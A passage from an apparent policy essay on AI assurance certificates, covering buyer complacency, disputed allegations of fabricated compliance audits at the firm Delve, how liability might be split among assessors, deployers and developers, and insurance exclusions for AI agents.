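Nobody seems to have directly measured whether assurance reports, or their thoroughness, affect purchasing decisions. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* includes what creates real demand for outside assurance in its open questions for 2026. Researchers could test the effect of reports by giving purchasing teams the same product with a thorough report, a thin one or none, and comparing their decisions.

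### Complacency and liability

One objection to certificates is that they make buyers careless. Anonymous former customers of Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, alleged that it had fabricated audit reports for hundreds of clients, and that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. Delve disputes the allegations. If they are true, many buyers accepted these reports without noticing anything wrong.

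This is a good argument against relying on a certificate alone, but a weaker one against having certificates, because a buyer that can't run its own tests would otherwise depend on the seller's word. Tahirkheli said that KPMG's own certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks", and that confidence would depend on continued monitoring and testing. The bank's purchasing rules could require managers to list what the certificates leave untested, and who will check it, before they approve a contract.

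A buyer can't currently count on a certificate to escape responsibility, although some object to certificates on that ground. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. Fathom says it is almost entirely unresolved how liability for AI should be divided between assessor, deployer and developer. It wants lawmakers to settle this, partly so that deployers can use evaluations in a legal defence.

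If lawmakers settle it, they should avoid making a certificate a complete defence. Suppose a trial costs the bank $30,000 and would prevent $100,000 of losses to its customers. The bank will pay for the trial if it would otherwise have to compensate them, but will skip it if a certificate is enough to avoid liability. A court could instead treat the certificate as one piece of evidence of reasonable care, and ask whether the bank checked the certificate's scope and kept monitoring the agent.

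Insurance doesn't remove the problem either. AIUC offers cover to both sellers of AI agents and their customers, but the bank would need to read the policy's exclusions as carefully as the certificate's. A policy that covered only version 4 would pay nothing if version 5 blocked the wrong customer's card.
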